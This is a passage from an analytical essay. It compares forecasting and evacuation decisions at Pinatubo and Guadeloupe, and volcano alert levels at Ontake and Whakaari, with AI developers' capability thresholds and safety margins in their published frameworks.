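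Clark's commanders ordered an evacuation the next day. About 14,500 Americans drove to Subic Bay Naval Station, about 40 kilometres from the volcano, while about 1,500 US personnel and a similar number of Filipino personnel stayed behind. Leaving Clark was politically difficult because the US and Philippine governments were negotiating over the future of the bases. The mayor of neighbouring Angeles City said that the Americans were overreacting and "causing panic".

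### What residents heard and did

Within a month of the eruption, PHIVOLCS surveyed 234 people who had lived in the evacuation zones. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports that 71% had known of the danger before 9 June and 82% before the first large explosion on 12 June. Some of those who knew had only noticed the signs for themselves, and about a quarter of the respondents had received no warning, official or otherwise, by 12 June.

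Evacuation orders reached 86% of them, but about a quarter of all respondents received theirs at least two days after it was issued. All but five people eventually left. Of the full sample, 58% left when and as advised, 11% left without an order or before receiving one, 23% delayed, and 6% sent only some of the household or let members return. Those who held back often thought the eruption would not reach them, or did not want to abandon animals and crops at harvest time. Some had no transport, and others trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them.

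The survey could include only survivors, so it probably understates how often warnings failed. Tayag and colleagues think the bias is small because few people died, but the survey leaves out the people whose decisions mattered most. In one settlement, a pastor persuaded reluctant residents to leave, but they decided to wait until morning and sheltered overnight in what they called caves. Pyroclastic flows buried the caves and killed everyone inside. Another group turned back on 15 June because they could not read the signs on the evacuation buses and were embarrassed after twice boarding the wrong one.

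Warnings worked best in communities where LAKAS, an Aeta organisation, was active. It made sure every member heard the warning and the order to leave. Its members had also seen a video of volcanic hazards that the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made in response to the Ruiz disaster. All the LAKAS respondents prepared and left promptly, except one old man who chose to stay.

The 1991 success made people quicker to react in 1992, sometimes too quick. That July a new lava dome began to grow and PHIVOLCS again declared Level 5, although only the area within 10 kilometres was considered dangerous. In a second survey, 8% of 130 people living 10 to 20 kilometres away said they had received an evacuation order. One municipal council had ordered people out because it expected a repeat of June 1991, and a radio announcer had wrongly reported that PHIVOLCS predicted an eruption within 72 hours.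 PHIVOLCS then reserved Level 5 for hazardous explosive eruptions and replaced "2 weeks" and "24 hours" in its alert levels with "days to weeks" and "hours to days".

### Deaths, lives saved and cost

The climax began at 1:42 p.m. on 15 June and lasted about nine hours. Typhoon Yunya arrived at the same time and soaked the falling ash, making it much heavier. Punongbayan and colleagues count 200 to 300 deaths, about 180 of them from collapsing roofs. They admit that they had treated ash more as a nuisance than as a deadly hazard. A later USGS account gives more than 840 deaths. Part of the difference may be deaths from lahars in later rainy seasons, which Live Science's *Pinatubo* includes in its total of more than 700.

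In USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs*, the two agencies estimate that their forecasts saved between 5,000 and 20,000 lives and at least $250 million in property, much of it aircraft and equipment from the American bases. The scientific response cost less than $1.5 million, the earlier work that made it possible roughly $15 million, and evacuating, housing and feeding people about $40 million. The total of about $56 million is less than a quarter of the value of the property saved.

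The agencies were estimating the value of their own work, and their estimates depend on how many people would have left without a forecast. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If 5,000 lives were at stake and each is valued at $100,000, the lowest figure USGS mentions, the avoidable loss was $500 million. Under the cost-loss rule, a $40 million evacuation was then worthwhile if the probability of an eruption was above 8%. By 6 June the scientists were confident that Pinatubo would erupt soon.

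### How narrow the success was

Christopher Newhall, who led the USGS team, has argued that the effort could easily have failed. *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (Newhall, 2021) goes through the points where it might have.

Several things could have prevented the warning before the team started work. The missionaries and Aetas might not have reported the April explosions promptly. Taal, a restless volcano closer to Manila, was already taking up much of PHIVOLCS's staff and equipment, and an eruption there could have left little for Pinatubo. USGS needed approval from the US Agency for International Development, which was at first unwilling to support the mission and suspected it was an excuse for research. Getting approval took two weeks, and the American ambassador had to intervene. Communist guerrillas controlled the volcano's upper slopes and could have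 blocked the fieldwork.

The scientists could also have misread their data by blaming the early earthquakes on a fault or taking the drop in gas as reassuring. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff had made the second mistake at Mount St Helens in April 1980, when he took low gas emissions as a sign that no serious eruption would follow. A serious eruption came six weeks later.

Even when the scientists interpreted the signs correctly, they still had to decide when to warn people. Some field scientists thought Punongbayan declared Level 5 too early. Newhall believes a more cautious director would have been late, but also that Punongbayan could have lost his job if the volcano had not erupted. A Philippine weather forecaster had lost his job over a lesser error.

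Officials and residents had to believe the warning too. Many had never thought of Pinatubo as a volcano, and some suspected the scientists of working for the American military or trying to grab land. Newhall credits the explosions of 12 June, which people could see in clear weather, with convincing most of the remaining sceptics. If the volcano had gone straight to its main eruption, more Aetas would have died, because evacuations were still under way on the morning of the 15th.

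The magma could have stalled at any time until the end of May, leaving the scientists with a false alarm. An eruption as large as the biggest prehistoric ones might have killed several hundred thousand people, many of them outside the mapped danger zone. Some warnings did fail. Advice about wet ash on roofs got lost amid the other news. Over Indochina, ash damaged more than a dozen aircraft whose pilots had received inadequate warning.

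Newhall was describing his own team's work, and nobody can rerun the eruption to check. But the dates support him on timing. On the evening of 3 June the scientists considered raising the alert to Level 3 and decided to wait. Evacuation was then recommended only for the 10-kilometre zone, and some people who had left it had gone home. Officials had planned a test of the warning network for 5 June, postponed it to the 8th, and never held it. If the main eruption had come on 4 June, the scientists would have had a good map and a correct diagnosis, but thousands of Aetas would probably still have been in their villages.

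USGS has given two different accounts of the role of luck. Its cost study attributes the low death toll to intensive monitoring and explicitly not to good luck. The introduction to *FIRE and MUD*, USGS's collection of research on the eruption, says that "luck also played a role", because the eruption was smaller than some earlier ones and smaller explosions beforehand persuaded doubters.

The second answer fits the evidence better. Harlow, Power and colleagues found in *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption* that only a week passed between the team recognizing that the earthquakes were unusual and the first large explosion. Before that week, the activity had looked much like unrest at other large volcanic systems that had gone on for years without an eruption. A faster build-up would have caught people at home, while a much slower one would have given evacuees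 time to lose patience and return. Richard Hoblitt, a USGS geologist on the team, told Live Science that the pace was "just about right for people to react to it".

The clear signs in June were useful only because of the work done in April and May. Ten days would hardly have been enough to install a seismic network, date the old eruptions, draw the map and brief three provincial governments. Visible signs also don't always make people leave, as the ashfall on Armero had shown.

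## Guadeloupe, 1976: an evacuation for an eruption that stayed small

In August 1976 the French authorities evacuated about 73,000 people from around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Some scientists feared an eruption like the one in 1902, when Mont Pelée, on nearby Martinique, destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre. But La Soufrière threw out only steam, old ash and rocks, and nobody died. Most residents stayed away for months, while the scientists advising the government argued in public about whether the danger was real.

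The evacuation was a false alarm, since the eruption that people feared never came. It is harder to say whether it was a mistake.

### A year of earthquakes

Between 1956 and mid-1975, the observatory on Guadeloupe recorded an average of 15 small volcanic earthquakes a month. A swarm in July 1975 doubled that rate, and larger swarms followed. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reports 296 earthquakes in the swarm of November and December 1975, and 2,713 between March and early July 1976. Michel Feuillard, who ran the observatory, warned the prefect in November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption. The prefect, who represented the central government on the island, asked for an evacuation plan and issued it in March 1976.

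The earthquakes were an ambiguous warning sign. Earthquake swarms on Montserrat, St Kitts and St Vincent had ended without an eruption, according to an April 1976 bulletin in the Smithsonian Global Volcanism Program's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption*. On 23 April Feuillard thought nothing was likely to happen for four months, but a week later he thought an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest continued. In May the President of France visited and asked for a policy of zero risk.

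On the morning of 8 July, a crack about 400 metres long opened in the volcano's dome, and an explosion of steam and dust darkened the surrounding area. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. The prefect evacuated the hospitals and the prison, then asked people to return to normal life. Nearly everyone was back by 22 July.

The volcano then became more active, and the observatory recorded 1,220 earthquakes in July and 5,989 in August. After another ash eruption on 12 August, the prefect began evacuating the nearest villages. Three scientists asked for an urgent meeting on 15 August and told officials that the process was "irreversible". They were Feuillard, Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, and John Tomblin, who then ran a seismic research unit in Trinidad and later inspected Ruiz. At 8:40 a.m. on the 15th, the prefect ordered everyone out of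 the danger zone. About 33,600 people had already left since the 12th, and the other 40,000 were out by 9 p.m. No one was hurt, though about 2,000 people refused to go.

### Magma or groundwater

The scientists disagreed about what was driving the explosions. In a phreatic eruption, hot rock or gas heats groundwater until it flashes into steam and blasts out pieces of old rock. The 1976 explosions were phreatic, and the blocks they threw landed no more than 1.6 kilometres away. In a magmatic eruption, fresh molten rock reaches the surface. At a volcano like La Soufrière, this could have sent pyroclastic flows into the towns.

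Both kinds of eruption can begin the same way, because rising magma heats the groundwater above it. At Pinatubo, steam explosions came ten weeks before the main eruption. The scientists on Guadeloupe therefore had to work out whether magma was rising.

They had little evidence to work with. The volcano had no geological map, according to *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008). Sulphur dioxide, which helped to identify magma at Pinatubo, was hard to measure reliably and could dissolve in the groundwater before reaching the surface. Readings of the ground's tilt changed with rain and sunshine. There were many earthquakes, some of them strong, but moving magma, hot gas or pressurised water could have caused them.

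The ash seemed to be clearer evidence. Magma that cools quickly turns to glass, so fresh glass in the ash would suggest that magma was close to the surface. Observers reported 40% fresh glass in the ash of 12 August, and 80% or more by the end of the month. But Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States analysed ash from the explosion of 30 August and found 95% altered old material and no fresh glass. By late September the scientists had withdrawn the earlier reports.

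Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, explain that people at the observatory had examined the samples hastily and mistaken clumps of clay for glass. The ash did contain less than 10% unaltered glass, but the same material lay in the ground around the volcano. Hincks and colleagues trace it to an eruption in about 1530, so even the real glass was not evidence of new magma.

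### Tazieff's case and the case for evacuation

Haroun Tazieff, a volcanologist famous for his films, was in charge of the volcano observatories of the Paris Institute of Earth Physics (IPGP). He visited Guadeloupe in July and gave his reasons for optimism in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (Tazieff, 1976). He put the chance of an eruption within several days at almost zero, and expected any eruption to take at least two days to reach its climax. He concluded that residents could count on about a week of calm, counted afresh each day as long as nothing changed.

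His reasons were mostly about what had come out of the volcano. The explosion of 8 July had been short and produced no fresh lava. The gas had been no hotter than boiling water, and the water from the vents had become much less acidic between 14 and 17 July. La Soufrière had not erupted violently in its recorded history. The earthquakes were on average about three kilometres down, and he thought magma as sticky as La Soufrière's would take months or years to rise from there.

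He also noted the continuing earthquakes, the fairly high proportion of sulphurous gases and the risk of mudflows. He warned that a longer and stronger eruption would be much harder to diagnose. He left for Ecuador in late July and was away when the activity increased. But he had suggested that the prefect consult Tomblin, who then supported the evacuation.

The case for leaving was that the volcanic unrest was growing and that a mistake could be disastrous. On 15 August Brousse told radio listeners that they were heading for catastrophe (de Vanssay 1979, *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe*). The memory of Mont Pelée made his warning easy to believe.

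The two sides also disagreed about lead time. Tazieff (1979), in *What is to be forecast*, argued that no known volcanic catastrophe had come at the very start of an eruption, so the authorities could wait until an eruption became threatening. But Feuillard and colleagues note that at least two eruptions in the Lesser Antilles, the island chain that includes Guadeloupe, produced devastating pyroclastic flows within two days of starting. Because a complete evacuation was expected to take three days (Beauducel and Besson), people who waited for the eruption could have run out of time.

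Claude Allègre, a geochemist often named as the main supporter of the evacuation, had no part in the original advice. He became director of the IPGP on 8 August and reached Guadeloupe on the 28th, nearly two weeks after the order. Tazieff returned the next day. On 30 August both men were at the summit when the volcano exploded, and falling blocks injured Tazieff and three others. Tazieff still thought the danger was slight, and on 31 August he said people could safely return to work during daylight.

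Allègre argued for keeping people away. On 15 September he and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation and that major events were likely within weeks or months. Five days later he told the prefect that the ash contained no fresh glass after all.

Allègre was also Tazieff's superior. In a letter of 6 September, Allègre (1976) proposed to abolish Tazieff's volcanology service and temporarily run the observatories himself. He justified this on administrative grounds, saying that Tazieff's tastes and many expeditions left him too little time for the work. The institute removed Tazieff from his post in October, but a court annulled the decision in 1981.

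Varet (2009), in *Haroun Tazieff (1914-1998)*, describes this as a power struggle in which Allègre forbade scientists on the island to speak publicly and used the crisis to win money and influence. Varet was a friend and colleague of Tazieff, so his view of Allègre's motives may be biased. But the letter shows that one party to a scientific dispute was taking control of the other's service while the evacuation was still under way. Residents had no good way to tell whether a disagreement was about the volcano or the institute.

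### The prefect's position

The prefect sided with the scientists who wanted an evacuation, but he relaxed it in stages. From 6 September residents could work in most of the zone during the day. On 15 September he used a new hazard map to reopen some areas completely, and later that month the authorities installed sirens in areas open during the day. In October he asked the government to have an international group of experts review the situation.

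He was less careful about uncertainty when he spoke in August. On the 16th he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. He may have been counting small explosions as something happening, but residents could easily have concluded that a disaster was nearly certain. Six days earlier, Tomblin had put the chance of a large eruption at only 12.5%, based on a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance of a large eruption if it was.

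An international committee chaired by the American geophysicist Frank Press met in Paris from 15 to 18 November. It judged that a dangerous eruption was now unlikely, though this could change, and asked for better monitoring. It also endorsed the August evacuation, according to Hincks and colleagues. Hours after the committee reported, the government announced that the last evacuees could go home on 1 December.

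The explosions then resumed, with nine between January and March 1977. Some were among the largest of the crisis, although there were far fewer earthquakes than in August. This time the residents stayed, and the eruption ended without seriously harming them.

### The cost to Guadeloupe

The evacuation cost about $342 million in 1976 dollars, or roughly $4,700 per evacuee. This figure leaves out uninsured belongings and farm animals. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, rank the crisis among the costliest eruptions of the twentieth century.

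Much of the burden fell on the town of Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital. The authorities already planned to move its banana port to Pointe-à-Pitre, the economic capital, and the evacuation strengthened that plan. Many residents of Basse-Terre felt abandoned. De Vanssay surveyed evacuees two years after their return and found, from 400 questionnaires, that some had suffered the psychological effects of a disaster even though the volcano had destroyed very little. People were relieved to leave at first, but grew exasperated as a stay of a few days turned into months.

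Komorowski and colleagues report that some people still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and that many believe officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons. The researchers also blame the public debate, in which a few strongly opinionated experts confidently contradicted each other and hardly discussed how much they didn't know. In 2008 Beauducel and Besson listed regaining the population's confidence among the observatory's priorities. The dispute probably caused much of the loss of confidence, because residents had heard one leading expert predict a catastrophe and another dismiss the danger.

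### A calculation made thirty years later

Hincks and colleagues tried to estimate how likely a magmatic eruption would have seemed if someone had combined all the evidence from 1976 consistently. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node is something that may or may not be true, such as "magma is rising". Arrows lead from causes to effects, and a table for each node gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. When someone enters their observations, the network calculates the likely causes and, from those, the likely outcome.

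A small example shows the effect of a single report. Suppose there is a 25% chance that magma is rising, and an analyst then reports fresh glass. Assume that analysts make such a report in 80% of cases when magma is rising and in 10% of cases when it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that magma is rising becomes

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73.

If hurried analysts mistake clay for glass half the time when there is no rising magma, the same report raises the chance to only about 35%. So the report's value depends heavily on how often analysts make that mistake.

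The Guadeloupe network had 16 nodes. Five stood for hidden processes, such as magma entering the chamber several kilometres down or rising from it. Ten stood for observations available at the time:

- the number of recorded earthquakes, the number that people felt, and a combined measure of earthquake activity
- earthquakes at shallow depth and continuous tremor
- two kinds of tilt measurement
- activity at the steam vents, sulphur dioxide and fresh glass.

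The last node was the outcome over the next three months, which could be no eruption, a phreatic eruption, a magmatic eruption or a magmatic blast (an explosion directed sideways).

There were too few past eruptions to estimate the probabilities from, so the researchers asked seven volcanologists, including themselves, over two days in November 2007. The experts estimated 62 quantities, such as how likely the ground was to deform if magma had entered at depth. For each one, every expert gave a best estimate and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value lay below the range and a 5% chance that it lay above. The researchers weighted the experts equally and ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn from the combined ranges, so the spread of the results reflected the experts' uncertainty.

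The estimated chance of a magmatic eruption or blast changed as follows:

| Date | Chance within three months |
|---|---|
| July 1975 to early July 1976 | Below 1%, even at the high end of the range |
| From 9 July 1976 | About 30% (median) |
| 13 August | Slightly lower |
| 31 August | About 40% (mean), the peak |
| After November | Noticeably lower, but still above the level before July |

On 31 August the most likely outcome was no eruption, with a mean probability of 50%. The ranges were very wide. The low end of the range for a magmatic eruption was close to its level before July, so the experts' answers were consistent with anything from almost no danger to a chance well above 40%. Earthquakes, especially shallow ones, were the most informative about the outcome, while the tilt and sulphur dioxide measurements of 1976 added little.

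Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible, and that the evidence did not justify the very definite views of some scientists. The conclusion about the scientists' views is more secure, because it rests on the width of the ranges. Whether the decision to evacuate was rational also depends on how many people an eruption would have killed and what the evacuation cost, and the network included neither.

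The researchers describe their support for the authorities as objective, but the probabilities were expert judgements made with hindsight. The seven experts knew that no magmatic eruption had followed, which may have lowered their estimates. They also knew that steam explosions had led to magmatic eruptions in later cases such as Pinatubo and Montserrat, which may have raised them. The group admitted that it could not fully return to the thinking of 1976, and that a 1979 study of the earthquakes may have influenced it. One of the researchers had helped to monitor the volcano during the crisis, and another had later directed the observatory. The group considered seven experts close to the minimum and thought that some of their probabilities, especially for a magmatic blast, might be too high.

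The network also underestimated the chance of the phreatic eruptions that did happen. From July it gave only about a 10% chance of one in the next three months, although one had just occurred and many more followed. The researchers had not included the effect of one explosion on the chance of another, and they acknowledge that including it would improve the model. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 40%.

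### Was the forecast wrong, or the decision?

Those who said a catastrophe was coming were wrong. But a single quiet outcome can't show that Tomblin's estimate of 12.5% was too high, because an event with that probability should fail to happen seven times out of eight.

Tazieff was right about the ash and that no magma would reach the surface, but he may have been wrong about what was happening underground. Feuillard and colleagues call the crisis a "still-born magmatic eruption", in which extra heat and gas from a magma chamber about six kilometres down drove the steam explosions. They cite earthquakes that moved upwards within hours and changes in the magnetic field. Allègre was a co-author, so he was partly defending his own position. But Hincks and colleagues describe this explanation as the more widely accepted one and cite later studies of chlorine in hot springs that support it. A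 rival explanation is that minerals sealed cracks in the rock and trapped hot water until the pressure broke through, with no change in the magma.

Tazieff's confidence was also risky as a general method. He misjudged Mount St Helens, which Varet recalls him calling a "Petite Soufrière". Beauducel and Besson list four volcanoes, including St Helens and Pinatubo, where magma erupted 53 to 186 days after the first steam explosion. Their list shows that several quiet weeks after 8 July were no guarantee of safety. It can't be used to estimate how often steam explosions lead to something worse, because they chose only volcanoes that went on to erupt.

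The decision should be judged on what the prefect could have known on 15 August. Tomblin's estimate is the best guide because he made it before the outcome was known and two days before the false report of fresh glass. If a large eruption would have killed 10,000 people had everyone stayed, a 12.5% chance of one means 1,250 deaths on average. Even at the full $342 million, evacuation would have cost about $270,000 per life saved. If the chance was only 1%, as someone closer to Tazieff's view might have thought, the cost would have been $3.4 million per life. By the cost-loss rule, evacuation was reasonable on Tomblin's estimate and much harder to defend on Tazieff's. Leaving was a sensible choice, given that the experts were so divided and the volcanic unrest was increasing.

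Keeping people away until December was a separate decision, and the case for it was weaker. By 20 September the prefect knew that the strongest evidence for magma near the surface had been a mistake. The observatory was still recording more than a hundred times the usual number of earthquakes, which justified some caution, and the partial reopening reflected that. But the independent committee that recommended a full return did not meet until mid-November, and it needed only four days. If the government had convened the committee in late September, it might have advised waiting a little longer, or many families might have gone home two months earlier.

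## Volcano alert levels and AI capability thresholds

In 1976 the prefect of Guadeloupe had no published scale for telling residents how worried the scientists were. Many observatories now publish alert levels that summarize how dangerous scientists judge a volcano to be. AI developers use capability thresholds for a similar purpose. In both cases, people are trying to decide how to respond to uncertain evidence before it arrives and someone has a reason to explain it away.

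### What an alert level describes

A level can describe what a volcano is doing now, forecast what it may do next, or tell people how to act. National scales mix these in different proportions:

| Country | Levels | What a level mainly describes | Who sets it | Who orders people out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Normal, Advisory, Watch, Warning | Present unrest, with a forecast added at the top two levels | USGS | State and local officials |
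| New Zealand | 0 to 5 | Present activity: 1 and 2 are unrest, 3 to 5 are eruptions of increasing size | GNS Science, the state geological institute (until 2025) | Civil defence authorities and police |
| Japan | 1 to 5 | Required action, from keeping away from the crater (2) to evacuating (5) | Japan Meteorological Agency | Mayors |
| Philippines | 0 to 5 | Present unrest and a forecast | PHIVOLCS | Local officials, on PHIVOLCS's advice |

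The Philippine scale developed from the five-level scheme of 1991, and PHIVOLCS has since written separate criteria for individual volcanoes. The only international standard is the set of colour codes that warn aircraft about ash. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories, explains that volcanoes behave too differently for a common scale, that observatories have unequal equipment, and that colours and numbers mean different things to different populations. In some countries, level 1 is the most dangerous.

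An alert level that describes present activity is easy to check, but residents have to work out for themselves how much danger it implies. A level that requires a specific action is clearer, but scientists have a reason to hesitate before raising it, because doing so closes the mountain to visitors.

Scientists may consider the consequences for people when they set an alert level, even if the level is only supposed to describe the volcano. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, ash columns were reaching 7 to 10 kilometres, but the national volcano agency kept the alert below its highest level because few people were at risk. It raised the alert to the highest level only when a lava dome was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would match the danger. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, rely on a scientist who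 knew the case for this example. The decision was probably sensible, but it would have misled anyone who read the level as a measure of the eruption.

### How often levels rose before eruptions

Winson and colleagues also checked how well alert levels had worked. They collected 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013, and plotted the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until its end. They then sorted the eruptions into five groups:

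| Group | What happened to the level | Share of eruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 5% |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not to a high alert | 14% |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 3% |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 39% |
| Missed | It never rose | 39% |

So observatories gave an adequate alert before only 19% of the eruptions, counting both "timely" and "almost".

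This figure understates how useful the scales are. About four-fifths of the eruptions were small, many of the volcanoes had few people nearby, and the study assessed alert levels rather than deaths. For larger eruptions, the share was about 30%. It was 29% at volcanoes with closed vents, where magma has to break through rock to reach the surface, and 15% at open-vent volcanoes that erupt often.

About a third of all alerts were not followed by an eruption within 30 days. The published percentages imply about 59 such alerts, compared with 43 that observatories raised before an eruption. So when observatories raised the level at a volcano that was not yet erupting, an eruption followed about four times in ten. That is much better than the 9% for the imaginary detector in the first section, partly because observatories raise levels only at volcanoes that already show signs of unrest.

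Better monitoring seemed to help. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14% of alerts were adequate, compared with 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and more equipment for measuring gas and ground movement. But the study only had data on how well each volcano was monitored when the study was done, and some observatories may have added instruments after an eruption surprised them.

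Winson and colleagues suspect that scientists also hesitate to raise alert levels because an alert may alarm the public, drive away tourists and create extra work. They recommend raising levels more freely, and note that premature alerts were very rare compared with missed and late ones. This is good advice where a higher level only means closer monitoring or a closed footpath, but it is less convincing where it means evacuating a town. The study did not measure the cost of alerts without eruptions, which was $342 million on Guadeloupe.

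### Ontake, 2014, and Whakaari, 2019

Mount Ontake, in central Japan, was at alert level 1, then labelled "normal", when it exploded at 11:52 a.m. on Saturday 27 September 2014. The summit was crowded with hikers who had come for the autumn leaves. The explosion left 63 people dead or missing.

The Japan Meteorological Agency recorded 52 small earthquakes on 10 September and 85 the next day, and its criteria listed 50 a day as a possible reason to move to level 2. But the count soon fell, and the agency saw no clear swelling of the ground or change in the steam. It published notices about the earthquakes but stayed at level 1. Level 2 would have closed the area within about a kilometre of the crater, where most of the victims were. Continuous tremor began only 11 minutes before the explosion, and the agency raised the level to 3 about 45 minutes after it.

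Bereaved families sued, and in 2022 a district court found that the agency had kept the alert level at 1 without properly considering the evidence. The court still dismissed the claim, because a proper review might not have raised the level in time. The Tokyo High Court rejected the families' appeal in 2024.

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off New Zealand's North Island that tourists used to visit. GNS Science raised its alert level from 1 to 2 on 18 November 2019 and warned that eruptions might be more likely than normal. On 3 December it added that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. The volcano erupted at 2:11 p.m. on 9 December with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died.

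Level 2 was the highest level New Zealand had for a volcano that was not erupting. It did not close the island, which was privately owned, and the tour companies kept running tours. Three days after the explosion the level was back at 2, while GNS Science estimated a 50 to 60% chance of another eruption within 24 hours. The alert level was therefore the same when tours were running as usual in November as when rescuers were afraid to land in December.

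The agency did not raise the alert level at Ontake, where a higher level would have kept people away. Scientists did raise the level at Whakaari, but this did not require anyone to act.

Both eruptions were phreatic, like the steam explosions on Guadeloupe. Such eruptions come with little warning because no magma has to travel to the surface. The water is already near the surface, far above its normal boiling point but kept liquid by pressure. If the rock above it cracks, or a pulse of hot gas raises the pressure until the rock gives way, some of the water flashes into steam and expands more than a thousandfold. This lowers the pressure on the water beneath, which flashes in turn. The process can take minutes, and whatever leads up to it may look like the volcano's usual unrest. Winson and colleagues write that small explosions like these have few or no discernible precursors, so scientists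 have no basis for raising the alert level.

Where a volcano can explode without warning, spending less time near the crater makes people safer, whatever the alert level. Suppose a deadly explosion comes without warning once every 20 years on average. A tourist who spends one hour in the crater has about a 1 in 175,000 chance of being there when it happens. A guide who spends 500 hours a year there has about a 1 in 350 chance each year. In 2015 Japan changed the label for alert level 1 from "normal" to a reminder that the volcano is active.

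### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the companies' thresholds.

| | Example of a threshold | Evidence | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Tests and other evidence, which the company weighs in a risk report every three to six months | The company keeps up protections such as filters, access controls and security. It only recommends stronger measures, for the whole industry | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
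| OpenAI | "High": a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Critical": it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one | Tests designed to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and with oversight by a board committee |
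| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability level": the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route | "Early warning evaluations", expert assessments and other information | A response plan, which usually means tighter security and safeguards on use | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's thresholds also cover hacking and AI that improves itself. Anthropic has other thresholds for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and for automated research. Google DeepMind's cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* quotes an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework that names three Google councils as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan.

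OpenAI has the strictest consequence on paper, saying it will halt further development if a model reaches a Critical threshold and the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it published the framework, which left the difficult part for later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects to this and adds that OpenAI never states how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

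In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had Critical hacking abilities. The company had reached this conclusion only the night before, from a few days of test results and the views of experts. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, like warning a town when scientists can no longer be sure its volcano will stay quiet for the next two weeks.

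Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past its AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That evidence would be hard to get in a close race, so the promise may seldom apply.

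Google DeepMind treats a model that has reached none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk. This is reasonable if the tests are good. But if weak elicitation has hidden an ability, the company will be in the same position as the Japan Meteorological Agency at Ontake, where the alert level was reassuring even though the volcano was dangerous.

### Safety margins below a threshold

Developers test at intervals, so a model could pass a threshold between two tests. Google DeepMind tries to prevent this by setting an "alert threshold" below the critical level. The alert threshold should be low enough to warn the company when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

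The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be larger than the progress models make between assessments. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80, the alert threshold is 65, and models gain 10 points between assessments. A model that scores 64 triggers no alert and will be at about 74 at the next assessment, still below 80. If progress doubles to 20 points, the same model will be at about 84, and the first alert will come after it has passed the critical level. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the margin too small.

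Companies can also raise an alert threshold. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far from it and the risks are acceptable, the company may raise the threshold. This is sometimes right, because a test can turn out to be easier than the dangerous task it stands for. But if a company raises the threshold every time a model reaches it, the margin between the threshold and the critical level will disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

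Anthropic used to have a numerical margin. Its first policy, in 2023, set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. It also called for new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold. Because the buffer was larger than this interval, a model that had just passed its tests should have been tested again before it could reach the threshold, if ability rose with compute as expected.

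Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. It now asks for a broader argument about risk. Its explanation is honest, but when the right size of a margin is uncertain, it is usually better to choose a generous one. The geologists at Pinatubo added one to two kilometres to the map when they did not know how far the next pyroclastic flows would reach.

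In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called "tracked capability levels", for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI had cut its levels from four to two a year earlier, keeping only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another online critique, concedes that the two dropped levels may have triggered nothing, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous each model was. Volcano scales support this argument. At Pinatubo, Levels 2 and 3 gave officials time to prepare even though neither meant an eruption was certain.

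### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research before observing what the threshold describes. The company can meet this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also do so if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation a plausible and substantial cause and further acceleration likely.

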